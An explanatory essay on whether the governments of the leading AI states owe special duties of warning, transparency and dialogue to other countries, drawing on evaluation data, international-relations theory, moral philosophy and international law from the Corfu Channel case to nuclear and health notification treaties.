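# The special responsibility of governments with the most advanced AI: transparency, dialogue and trust between states

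## In what sense a government holds advanced AI

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence. The two governments can regulate those companies, and they sometimes learn what a new system can do before anyone else outside the firm. The idea of a special responsibility is that this position gives a government duties to other states that other governments do not have, for instance to warn them of dangers, to talk with rivals or to disclose what it knows. Proposals for carrying out these duties borrow a good deal from cold-war diplomacy, especially confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce mistrust between states without limiting what they may possess. Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison, but a nuclear power owns and guards its warheads, whereas hardly any government built or owns the AI systems in question.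 It is therefore not obvious what it means to say that a government *has* them.

### Models, weights and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out a long task on a computer. Training produces a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called weights or parameters. The developer runs huge amounts of text and practice tasks through thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the numbers little by little to improve the output. For a leading model this can take more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The finished file is quick to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it has the model.

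Control of a model therefore depends largely on what the developer does with the file of weights. Developers of open-weight models post the file online for anyone to download, while others keep it and sell only the model's answers, usually through an API, a connection over which customers' software sends requests. This arrangement was the most common in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models in the Stanford survey. It lets the developer refuse a customer, watch for misuse, place filters around the model or withdraw it altogether. The developer loses these controls once the weights are public, because users who run the file on their own machines can leave out the filters and retrain the model to answer dangerous requests. Some models are not released at all, and only the developer's staff and selected partners can use them.

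Testers find out what a model can do by running evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent security flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible steps the model achieves, from crashing the program to running code of its choosing.

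Such a score depends on the conditions of the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the Chinese open-weight model's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when testers left out a prompt that the developer, Z.ai, had supplied. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between two of Anthropic's recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself, so that no answers could have leaked into the training data. An evaluation measures what a model did with a given budget and set of tools, and with its safeguards on or off, so a poor score is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task at all.

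### How much sits in two countries

For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count is rough because researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the industry, pick the models by hand and assign them to countries by their authors' institutions. Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data, 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

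China's share is uncertain because customs records don't include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s reached China through 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of the country's total. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, so Taiwan matters more to advanced AI than the number of models developed there suggests.

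On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's tests in 2026 point to a similar gap. In April, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, and GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly equalled an OpenAI model from the previous December. Yet Stanford HAI (2026) gave the best American model a lead of just 2.7% in March, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

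These figures conflict less than they seem to. The shrinking gap in the Stanford report is a gap in Arena scores, as Rogelberg (2026) explained in Fortune. Arena is a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Its ratings work like chess ratings, so a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. With top ratings near 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage itself means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Everyday questions also do not separate strong models well. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 99.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, but on ExploitBench GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 against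 57.2.

Hard tests matter more to a government worried about dangerous capabilities, and the United States was well ahead on those in the summer of 2026. CAISI belongs to one of the competitors, but its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly reported a similar finding about Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Positions also shift quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in one general ranking in July to ninth by mid-September, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

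Chinese developers derive part of their capability from American models and chips. The forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates homegrown capability, based on domestic chips, talent and data, from capability that rests on American sources, such as smuggled chips and distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one). Losing access to those sources can delay new models. According to people familiar with the companies, cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Z.ai's next flagship was late partly because American firms had become better at blocking distillation. They also said Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it lost its computing power abroad.

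### Four ways of holding

If holding advanced AI means owning it, governments hold very little. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI (2026). Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* reports that experts who met at the University of Pennsylvania in October 2025 likewise found that private labs, chipmakers, utilities and cloud firms were making the large investments in infrastructure.

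Legal jurisdiction is the power to make rules that bind the owner, and it can extend abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has put licensing requirements on Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, so the US government now regulates what a Chinese firm may rent in a third country. A government can also leave this power unused. Under the executive order of June 2026, American developers may give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before they release it. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a change of course. According to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026), the arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

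Those 30 days are an example of privileged access, which a government can have without owning or controlling anything. CAISI has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 and has renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This matters because testers learn little about a model's capabilities if it only refuses their requests. CAISI's figures for Mythos Preview come from a version without the outer filters. Other states cannot easily tell how much the US government sees this way, because in September the White House had still not published the testing framework it settled in August, according to CBS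 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Governments often learn of dangers unknown to others through such access, but access is neither necessary nor sufficient. A government may have a model but no staff able to find what is wrong with it. Another may learn of a danger from its intelligence service or a worried employee without ever using the model. This advantage also fades once the model is released, because outsiders can then test it themselves.

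| | Ownership | Legal jurisdiction | Privileged access | Knowledge others lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very little; companies own models and chips | Strong over developers and chip exports, light on releases | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Yes, for unreleased and restricted models |
| China | Mostly companies | Strong over its developers | Probable, with little on public record | Little for open-weight models |
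| United Kingdom | Very little | Partial | Yes, by agreement | Yes, mostly about other countries' models |
| A state that downloads | A copy of the weights | Over users at home | None | None |

China has jurisdiction over the second-strongest group of AI developers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI also require many providers to pass a security assessment before they open a service to the public, but the rules mostly cover what a chatbot may say, and an official could apply them without learning much about hacking or biology. China's biggest difference from the United States is that its government can know little that others cannot. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers. Chinese officials cannot do the same with Claude or GPT, whose weights are on American companies' servers. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September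 that such models make it easier to find and exploit software flaws.

Britain is nearly the reverse case. It was credited with one notable model in 2025, and its best claim to a frontier developer is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent, and which Epoch AI lists under both countries. However, Britain's testing institute is good enough that developers and the US government work with it. In the Kimi K3 study, the two institutes compared the Chinese model with American models whose outer filters were turned off, which no ordinary customer could do. Britain is a holder state by knowledge but hardly by ownership, and its access would shrink if the companies or the US government changed their minds about providing it.

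A state that downloads an open-weight model comes closest to owning one, because nobody can take its copy back. It still needs the means to run the model. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, from November 2026, builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. At one byte each, these take up 750 gigabytes, more than the memory of any single AI chip on sale. The copy also does not put the state at the frontier. Epoch AI (2026) calculated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The state has no say over the developer and does not see new models before their release, and experts elsewhere can discover anything its own experts find in the weights.

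### The models nobody outside has seen

Nearly all the comparisons above concern models that the public can use. Developers test models and use them internally before selling them, and they may never sell some of them. Outsiders have no good way to measure how far the internal models are ahead of the public ones. Developers are publishing less even about the models they release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, or how long they trained them.

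Holder states know only modestly more than other states about a released model, since any competent institute can buy access and test it. Other states may know nothing about an unreleased one. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before launch, and the government gets access for the full 30 days before launch. Officials then see the model two months after the company does. If the usual four-month lag holds, a state that depends on downloads gets something comparable seven months after the company and five months after those officials. If the company keeps the model for itself or a few partners, but an agreement gives government testers access, those testers learn things about it that other states have no set date for learning.

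Even the holder state may not know about a model that a company has built. If the review period is counted back from the release date, it never begins for a model that has none, though the company can still use that model to write software, speed up research or find security flaws. Only the company knows about the model unless a wider agreement or a legal demand leads it to inform the government.

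In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions and may miscalculate. Governments can try to reduce this uncertainty through talks. Track I talks are meetings between officials who speak for their governments. Track II talks are meetings between experts who do not, often academics, former officials or company researchers. Neither format fits AI very well, because the people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that made it. They have no seat of their own in Track I talks, and in Track II talks they may have to keep their employer's information confidential.

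## Why greater capability might bring special duties

Scholars of international relations debated whether power brings responsibility long before frontier AI existed. In 1939 the British scholar Alfred Zimmern hoped that moral responsibility would one day transform power so completely that "Great Responsibles" would replace the Great Powers. Forty years later the American theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that the most capable states do take on special responsibilities, but out of self-interest, to look after a system that favours them. Loke cites both men in *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility* and observes that such claims leave open who has the responsibility, to whom, for what and why. For AI, the reason for a duty matters most because it largely determines what the duty is.

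### From great powers to particular problems

The best-known account is in Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), which examines how states keep some order among themselves with no government above them. For Bull, a great power must have at least one peer of similar standing, which rules out ancient Rome. It must also be in the front rank militarily, and its own leaders and people, as well as other states, must believe that it has special rights and duties. Bull did not count Napoleonic France or Nazi Germany as great powers because, despite their military strength, they were not recognized as having those rights and duties.

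Bull thought great powers can serve international order by managing their relations with one another and by using their power over smaller states to settle or contain disputes. Managing their relations includes preventing war by accident or miscalculation and reducing misunderstandings of each other's words and actions, which is close to what American and Chinese officials now want from talks about AI. Bull warned that he was describing roles great powers can play and sometimes do, not how they usually behave. In 1980 he titled an article on the two superpowers "The Great Irresponsibles?"

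Bull tied these duties to a state's overall rank. The United States and China rank high with or without AI, while Britain's unusual access to American models would count for very little. A later book, *Special Responsibilities* (Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues, 2012), is more useful here because it examines responsibilities one problem at a time. It opens with a 2009 press conference in China at which President Obama, standing beside President Hu Jintao, welcomed "a role in which a growing economy is joined by growing responsibilities". Obama assumed that duties grow with resources. The book argues that the link is looser, because a state's capabilities turn into legitimate power only when other states accept its role, and acceptance varies from one problem to the next.

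States' special responsibilities are more clearly defined for nuclear weapons than for climate change or global finance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out different obligations for nuclear and non-nuclear states. On climate, rich countries caused most of the problem but cannot solve it without China and India, so agreement about who should do what has been fragile. In finance, private firms, markets and informal networks have diluted the American role so much that it is no longer clear whether anyone is responsible. AI looks most like finance, since companies own most of the models and chips.

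*Special Responsibilities* also argues on moral grounds that special responsibilities should go to whoever can make the biggest difference to the people most vulnerable to a global risk. In a 2013 review of the book, the political scientist Stephen Walt doubted that this has much to do with how states behave. He suggested that Washington and Moscow may have cut their nuclear arsenals simply to save money and steady their relations, and pointed out that few great powers use their strength to benefit the most vulnerable. That is a good reason to expect governments to neglect duties that go against their interests. But it doesn't show that they have no such duties, any more than widespread tax evasion shows that nobody owes tax.

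Two moral philosophers give more exact accounts of who is responsible. In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), David Miller considers how to decide who should put right a bad situation when no rule settles it. The responsibility could fall on whoever caused the situation, is to blame for it, is best able to help, or shares a community with the victims. Miller finds that each of these principles gives bad answers if used alone. He concludes that any of these links can make an agent responsible, and that when several agents have links, responsibility should fall on the one with the strongest. Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), relies on the single principle that if your interests depend heavily on what I choose to do, I have a special responsibility to protect them, even if I promised nothing and did not cause the danger.

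Applied to AI, these ideas produce four arguments, which politicians and commentators tend to run together.

### The capacity to prevent harm

The argument from capacity has three premises:

1. Advanced AI could seriously harm people in other countries.
2. A holder state, meaning one with jurisdiction over frontier developers or privileged access to their models, can prevent a good part of that harm, and most other states cannot.
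3. Whoever can prevent serious harm at a reasonable cost ought to do so, especially if nobody else can.

Suppose an American company's new model turns out to be very good at breaking into the software that hospitals use around the world. The US government can ask the company to delay the release and can press the software's makers to repair it. A health ministry in a small country can do neither. The argument that this greater ability gives the US government a special duty doesn't require anyone to be at fault.

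The argument from capacity supports duties to test models, to regulate developers and to help other countries protect themselves. It does not support openness for its own sake, because telling other governments about a harmless model prevents nothing. Nor does it apply only to the country with the best models, since Taiwan can act through its chip factories and Britain through its testers. One of Miller's objections is that it ignores how agents came to have their capacity. A government that spent years hiring testers would owe more than one that never bothered. This would be less unfair if the country with the testers had a duty to do the work and others had a duty to help pay for it.

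The premise that a holder state can prevent the harm faces the objection that unilateral duties benefit rivals. If Washington makes American developers wait six months, Chinese developers may catch up, and the dangerous capability would then be developed anyway, under a government that promised nothing. This objection is strong against a duty to slow down or give technology away, but weak against a duty to help foreign hospitals repair their software, which would not set the leader back in the race. A government can also make its restraint conditional on a rival's doing the same. According to a passage that Loke quotes from Bukovansky and colleagues, special responsibilities require reciprocity, and states owe them partly to their peers. But a conditional duty is weaker, because the rival can cancel it by refusing.

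Other critics argue that governments owe protection to their own citizens first, and Walt notes that leaders are rewarded for looking after their own people. Goodin answered a general version of this objection in a 1988 article, "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" In his view, a state's duties to its citizens are a way of dividing up duties that everyone has to everyone. It usually works best for each state to look after its own people, but where a state cannot protect them, this division has failed and the duty falls back on others who can help.

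One can reject Goodin's theory and still accept that governments should help foreigners when this requires little sacrifice from citizens, since putting citizens first does not mean giving outsiders nothing. Bukovansky and colleagues apply a similar limit in their climate case, holding the United States responsible partly because it can act without impoverishing its own people. The objection that citizens come first is much stronger when helping foreigners endangers citizens. For example, warning other countries about a flaw in hospital software may also help an enemy attack hospitals at home.

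### Creating the risk

A factory owner who pollutes a river owes something to the people downstream, even if a richer neighbour could clean it up more cheaply. The corresponding argument about AI has three premises. The first is that people who expose others to serious danger without their consent must take care and must help if things go wrong. The second is that some developers create such dangers by building or releasing a powerful model. The third is that a state shares the responsibility if it encouraged those developers, or if it could have controlled them but chose to let them go ahead.

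On this argument, a state should insist on precautions, warn people whom its developers' models endanger, stop work that is too dangerous and help repair any damage. It has no special duties for models made by developers in other countries. Whether it leads in AI is also irrelevant, because a careless developer with a weaker model can create more risk than a careful developer with the best one. Miller distinguishes causing a harm from being to blame for it. A government that could not have foreseen what a model would do might still have to help the victims, though nobody could fairly accuse it of recklessness.

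An obvious reply is that companies are the true holders. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, lists private development among the ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and he points out that many American companies are competing to develop the technology, so more parties have to join any discussion of its risks. The objection attacks the step from what a developer does to what its state owes. But a government with jurisdiction could forbid a release, and one that makes its safety review voluntary has chosen how much risk to allow. The defence works better for dangers that no official knew about or could reasonably have discovered. (International law has its own rules on when a private firm's conduct counts against a state.)

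Companies keep their own duties when a state acquires some. Bukovansky and colleagues assign responsibilities to "nonstate actors" as well as states. What happened in finance is still worrying, because when many firms and regulators share responsibility, each can blame the others.

Actions in several countries can also contribute to the same harm. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model partly on an American model's answers and posts the weights online. A criminal in a third country then removes the safeguards and uses the model to shut down a port. The criminal deserves most of the blame but cannot pay for the damage. The American company supplied some of the capability, perhaps against its will. Of the governments involved, China's had the last good opportunity to prevent the harm, before the weights went online. Miller's approach helps here because it lets one compare each party's connection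 to the harm without pretending that only one party is responsible.

### Knowing what others cannot know

Suppose that government testers find, three weeks before a model's release, that it can take over the control systems of a common type of water pump. The argument that they should warn other governments needs four premises. The danger must be serious. The other governments must be unable to discover it in time. They must be able to use the warning, perhaps by disconnecting the pumps. And the warning must not do more harm than silence, for example by teaching attackers a method they did not know.

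Goodin's idea fits this case especially well, because the safety of people abroad now depends on whether a few officials decide to warn other governments. The duty is narrow, though. It requires a prompt warning to the states in danger, including unfriendly ones, and it covers any model the testers know about, whoever made it. It doesn't require the testers to hand over the weights, explain every test or delay the launch, and it weakens once the model is public.

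Under this argument, the United States currently has a greater duty than China, because so many leading Chinese models are open-weight. But if knowledge were the only source of duty, a government that never examined a model would have nothing to report, and an official could avoid the duty by declining a briefing. The argument from capacity removes this loophole, because a state that can easily find dangers ought to look for them.

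The premise that other states cannot find out for themselves has an uncomfortable history. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state in the late 1990s, called her country the "indispensable nation" and said it "sees further than others do". Walt recalls the remark and notes that governments sometimes use claims of special responsibility to exempt themselves from rules that weaker states must follow. The United Nations charter gave five states much of the responsibility for peace, along with permanent Security Council seats and a veto. Bisley's *Great Powers in the Changing International Order* (2012) describes the founders' aim as "harnessing power to principle". An essay on the website E-International Relations raises a related problem with Bull's theory, which is that it is hard to tell whether great powers are managing smaller states or simply getting their way.

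One objection is that special duties license special privileges. This has force against the claim that if only one state has the relevant knowledge, it alone should decide, for instance, which countries may use a model. But that claim assumes the state will also judge fairly for everyone else, an assumption the duty to warn doesn't depend on. A warning reduces the leading state's advantage, because other governments then depend less on what it chooses to tell them.

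### Benefiting from the lead

The leading country's companies earn money from their models, its treasury collects tax, and its armed forces and diplomats may gain an advantage, while people elsewhere bear part of the risk. This seems unfair, so those who gain should contribute to everyone's protection. Miller added benefit to his principles in a 2007 book, *National Responsibility and Global Justice*. It was not among those in his 2001 article.

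The argument from benefit is the weakest of the four. A country that develops a good vaccine and sells it abroad has no extra duties merely because it made a profit. The argument needs the premise that the benefit comes from an activity that endangers others, but creating that risk is already most of the reason for the duty. The gains are also hard to trace. A clinic in Nairobi benefits from using an American model, while most Americans own few shares in the company that sold it.

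Benefit can still help decide who should pay. A country that hosts data centres or sells chips may profit from frontier AI without building any models, and it seems fair to ask it for money. The duties that follow from benefit are financial or practical, such as paying for defences, training foreign experts and offering cheap access to useful systems. They do not include warning other states or talking to a rival.

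### Where the arguments disagree

| Duty of the holder state | Capacity | Creating the risk | Knowledge | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn states in danger | Yes, if they can act on it | Yes, about its developers' models | Yes, about any model | No |
| Test and regulate at home | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Help others protect themselves | Yes | Yes, against its developers' models | Only by warning them | Yes, mainly with money |
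| Talk with rivals | If it reduces the danger | Weak support | No | No |
| Share technology | Only if it prevents harm | No | No | Perhaps access to useful systems |

The moral arguments give little support to talks between rivals. The argument from capacity supports talks only if they make things safer, which also depends on the other side. Bull's theory gives them stronger support because it treats managing relations with other great powers as part of a great power's role. An American official who wants a moral reason to talk to Beijing will probably find Bull more useful than Miller.

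Only some of the arguments apply when the leading country has created no risk. A country's developers might have the best models in the world, keep them under strict control and endanger nobody. The argument from creating the risk would then not apply, and the argument from benefit mostly wouldn't either, but the country could still help and might know things that others don't. British testers were in a similar position when they helped to measure the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the Chinese model. Britain had not created the risk, so its duties to other countries were based on its skill and what it had learned.

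Suppose that developers in a country eight months behind the leader publish their models' weights with poor safeguards, and most AI-assisted attacks use those models. That country's government, rather than the leader's, then has the main duty to impose precautions and help the victims. The leader's government has a different duty, to warn other countries, because its lead gives it some advance knowledge of what everybody else will soon be able to do. If its officials saw a capability in an American model in January, they can guess roughly what anyone will be able to download by September, and other countries could use the intervening months to prepare.

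It is hardest to base special duties on greater capability when the lead is short, because a lead alone cannot justify a duty that takes longer to carry out than the lead lasts. Beijing Review's *Balancing capability and responsibility* (2026) reports that people in the industry generally estimate the gap between Chinese and American systems at around six months. That is long enough to warn other governments and repair a good deal of software, but too short for most diplomacy. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Sullivan recalls that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate.

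Duties that depend on having the most advanced AI pass to a new country when it takes the lead. This gives the current leader a selfish reason to issue warnings, since it may want them from another country next year. It also weakens the complaint about rewarding rivals, but only if the leader believes it could lose its place. A country keeps the duties that come from creating a risk, so if its developers release dangerous model weights, it remains responsible for them however far behind it falls.

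### Who claims the responsibility, and what they gain by it

The atomic bomb prompted an early claim that greater capability in a new technology brings special duties. On 15 November 1945, President Truman read reporters a declaration he had signed with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1945), the three leaders placed the responsibility for peaceful use of the discoveries on "the whole civilized world", but added that their own progress "demands that we take an initiative in the matter". They supported this by noting that their three countries possessed the essential knowledge.

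The duties they accepted were limited. They offered to exchange basic science and scientists with any nation that would fully reciprocate, and they proposed a United Nations commission to work on controls. They would not share details of industrial use until "effective enforceable safeguards" existed, because much the same methods could be used to make bombs.

This position suited the three countries, because they could keep their secrets and still appear generous as long as negotiations over safeguards continued. Dendy (2021), in *Declaration on the Atomic Bomb*, describes Truman as the leader of the only nation that had made and used atomic weapons, while the Soviet Union was working on its own. The three countries also had a sound reason to insist on safeguards. Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) presents the declaration as the first of many attempts to control the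 bomb, and argues that secrecy could not keep civilian and military uses apart, so governments would need political bargains. The signatories themselves wrote that no nation could have a monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with no such safeguards in place.

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to those developing frontier AI. In practice these are nearly all companies, and a government would be included only if it built such systems itself. The declaration is therefore not a similar admission by leading states, though it is sometimes taken as one. It supports the argument that creating a risk brings a special duty to address it, but applies that argument to developers.

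The declaration is more even-handed about states. The signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and therefore best addressed through cooperation, in a sentence quoted in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). The United States and China could both sign without conceding that they owed other countries more than those countries owed them, and smaller states got an acknowledgement that the dangers cross borders. Thomas Greminger, who wrote the article and directs the centre, does not rely on special duties either. He expects cooperation to come from a shared instinct for self-preservation, a motive consistent with Walt's view.

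Chinese state media use the language of duty more freely. *AI for good* (2026), published in June by the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, urges "major countries" in its headline to shoulder their responsibility. In Chinese diplomacy the phrase usually means the great powers, including China, so using it asserts China's status as well as accepting a duty. Cui Yige, who wrote the article, reports experts' view that AI is a shared asset of humanity and that China and the United States should cooperate so that everyone benefits. Much of the article concerns American conduct, including a lobby group's publicity campaign, a bill in Congress to restrict research cooperation, and Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had obtained its data illegally. In practice, Cui's version of responsibility would require Washington to remove barriers, and Chinese companies would be among the first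 to gain.

A month later, two writers in Beijing Review presented China as already doing its part. They cited an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed the day before a conference in Shanghai. Friedmann (2014), in a doctoral thesis on great powers, found that talk of the "responsible great power" had revived because of doubts about whether rising states would fit into the liberal international order. Western governments used the phrase to tell countries such as China what their growing strength required of them, and Chinese writers now use similar language to judge the United States.

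American statements combine responsibility with rivalry. Sullivan writes that "superpowers bear responsibility for managing the risks associated with powerful technologies", and in the same essay that he worked hard in office to keep America's lead. On 10 November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York that the United States and China needed to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". The Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) shows that he was speaking of both countries, and so granting China a share in leadership. President Trump, by contrast, had said in July that America's goal must be to "dominate the future", and in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

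Bessent uses the phrase to defend talks with a rival to listeners who mostly want to win. "Leadership" could mean a duty to the whole world, a duty to China as the other leader, or America's wish to stay in front, and he does not have to say which he means. He was more specific about a practical step, saying that the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Knowing about an incident supports a duty to warn others, but this channel covers only one other state, while people in many more could be in danger.

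Loke distinguishes the responsibilities a state claims for itself from those that others assign to it, and the two do not always match. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt wanted China to be one of four powers policing the peace. Chiang Kai-shek, China's leader, embraced the idea and told his people that their nation was responsible for the world's interests as well as its own. Winston Churchill said it was "quite untrue" that China was a world power equal to Britain, the United States or Russia. The United States and China now both claim special responsibility for AI. Such claims are easy to make, but other governments can quote them back if either country fails to give a warning.

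## Duties to warn and to prevent harm in international law

International law has a principle similar to the moral argument that whoever learns of a hidden danger should warn others. It comes from a 1949 judgment about naval mines, and courts and treaty-makers have since applied similar reasoning to pollution, nuclear accidents and climate change. No comparable treaty requires states to warn each other about dangers from advanced AI, and some lawyers and governments doubt that the general rules cover software or dangers that private companies create.

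### Mines and fumes

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain sued Albania at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. The judges never established who had laid the mines, but they held Albania liable, by eleven votes to five, because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

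The hard part was proving that Albania knew about the mines. The judges refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but they let Britain rely on inference because a victim cannot collect evidence inside another country. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and tests at the site showed that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. Albania might have learned of the mines only the night before, too late to alert all shipping, but a lookout reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion. In the judges' view, Albania should have used that time to warn them. It had this duty even though the two countries were on terrible terms and Albanian guns had fired at British cruisers in the same strait that May.

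The judges derived this duty from "elementary considerations of humanity", from the freedom of navigation, and from every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. They also found that Britain had broken the law by sweeping the channel for mines without permission three weeks later. So a state that suspects a hidden danger in a neighbour's territory may have a claim to be warned of it, but has no right to enter that territory without permission to investigate.

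The earlier Trail Smelter case concerned a private company whose smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, had emitted fumes that damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal declared that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the company's conduct and ordered limits on emissions that varied with the weather and the growing season. The precedent is narrower than it is often taken to be, because Canada had agreed beforehand to pay for earlier damage and to let the tribunal assess the rest.

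Lawyers call the standard behind these cases due diligence. A state must take the measures that a reasonably careful government would take to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states. A state that does so has not broken the rule, even if harm occurs. In an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, the ICJ described the standard as stringent, applied it to the regulation of private emitters, and held that a state must do more as its capacity grows. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but it is probably the nearest thing in general law to a special responsibility, although the duty itself is the same for every state.

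### What a careful state does beforehand

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of jurists who draft rules for the United Nations, completed 19 articles on preventing cross-border harm. They cover lawful but hazardous activities, including those with a small chance of causing disaster and those with a high chance of causing lesser but still significant harm.

Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant near a border. Its government must require a permit and have the danger to the neighbouring country assessed. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government notifies the neighbour, hands over the technical information and waits up to six months for a reply before deciding on the permit. Either government can ask for consultations to look for precautions that balance the plant's benefits against the danger. If they cannot agree, the plant may go ahead, provided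 its government takes the neighbour's interests into account. The two governments keep exchanging information while the plant operates, and in an emergency the host must alert the neighbour by the fastest means it has.

A neighbouring state that has not been notified, but has reasonable grounds for concern, can request notification and is entitled to a documented explanation if the host state refuses. The host may withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, but it must cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. A government could use one of these two exceptions to withhold almost anything of interest about an unreleased AI model.

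The UN General Assembly has commended the articles to governments but has not turned them into a treaty. Some of the steps still bind states as custom, which is law that arises from what states generally do in the belief that they are legally required to do it. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along its river border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risk. Because the failure to assess the risk was itself the breach, officials cannot escape a duty to warn by choosing not to learn about a risk, at least in environmental law.

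Few AI developers could delay a launch by six months for foreign comments, because they could lose their whole lead in that time.

### Two treaties with a trigger and a deadline

The Soviet government did not announce the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, set similar notification rules for disease.

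| | Nuclear convention (1986) | Health Regulations (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state | An event that meets two of four criteria: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to prompt limits on travel or trade. A few diseases always count |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the government has assessed the event |
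| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | WHO, which informs other states |
| If a government stays silent | The agency can ask, but depends on the answer | WHO can use other sources and ask for a reply within 24 hours |

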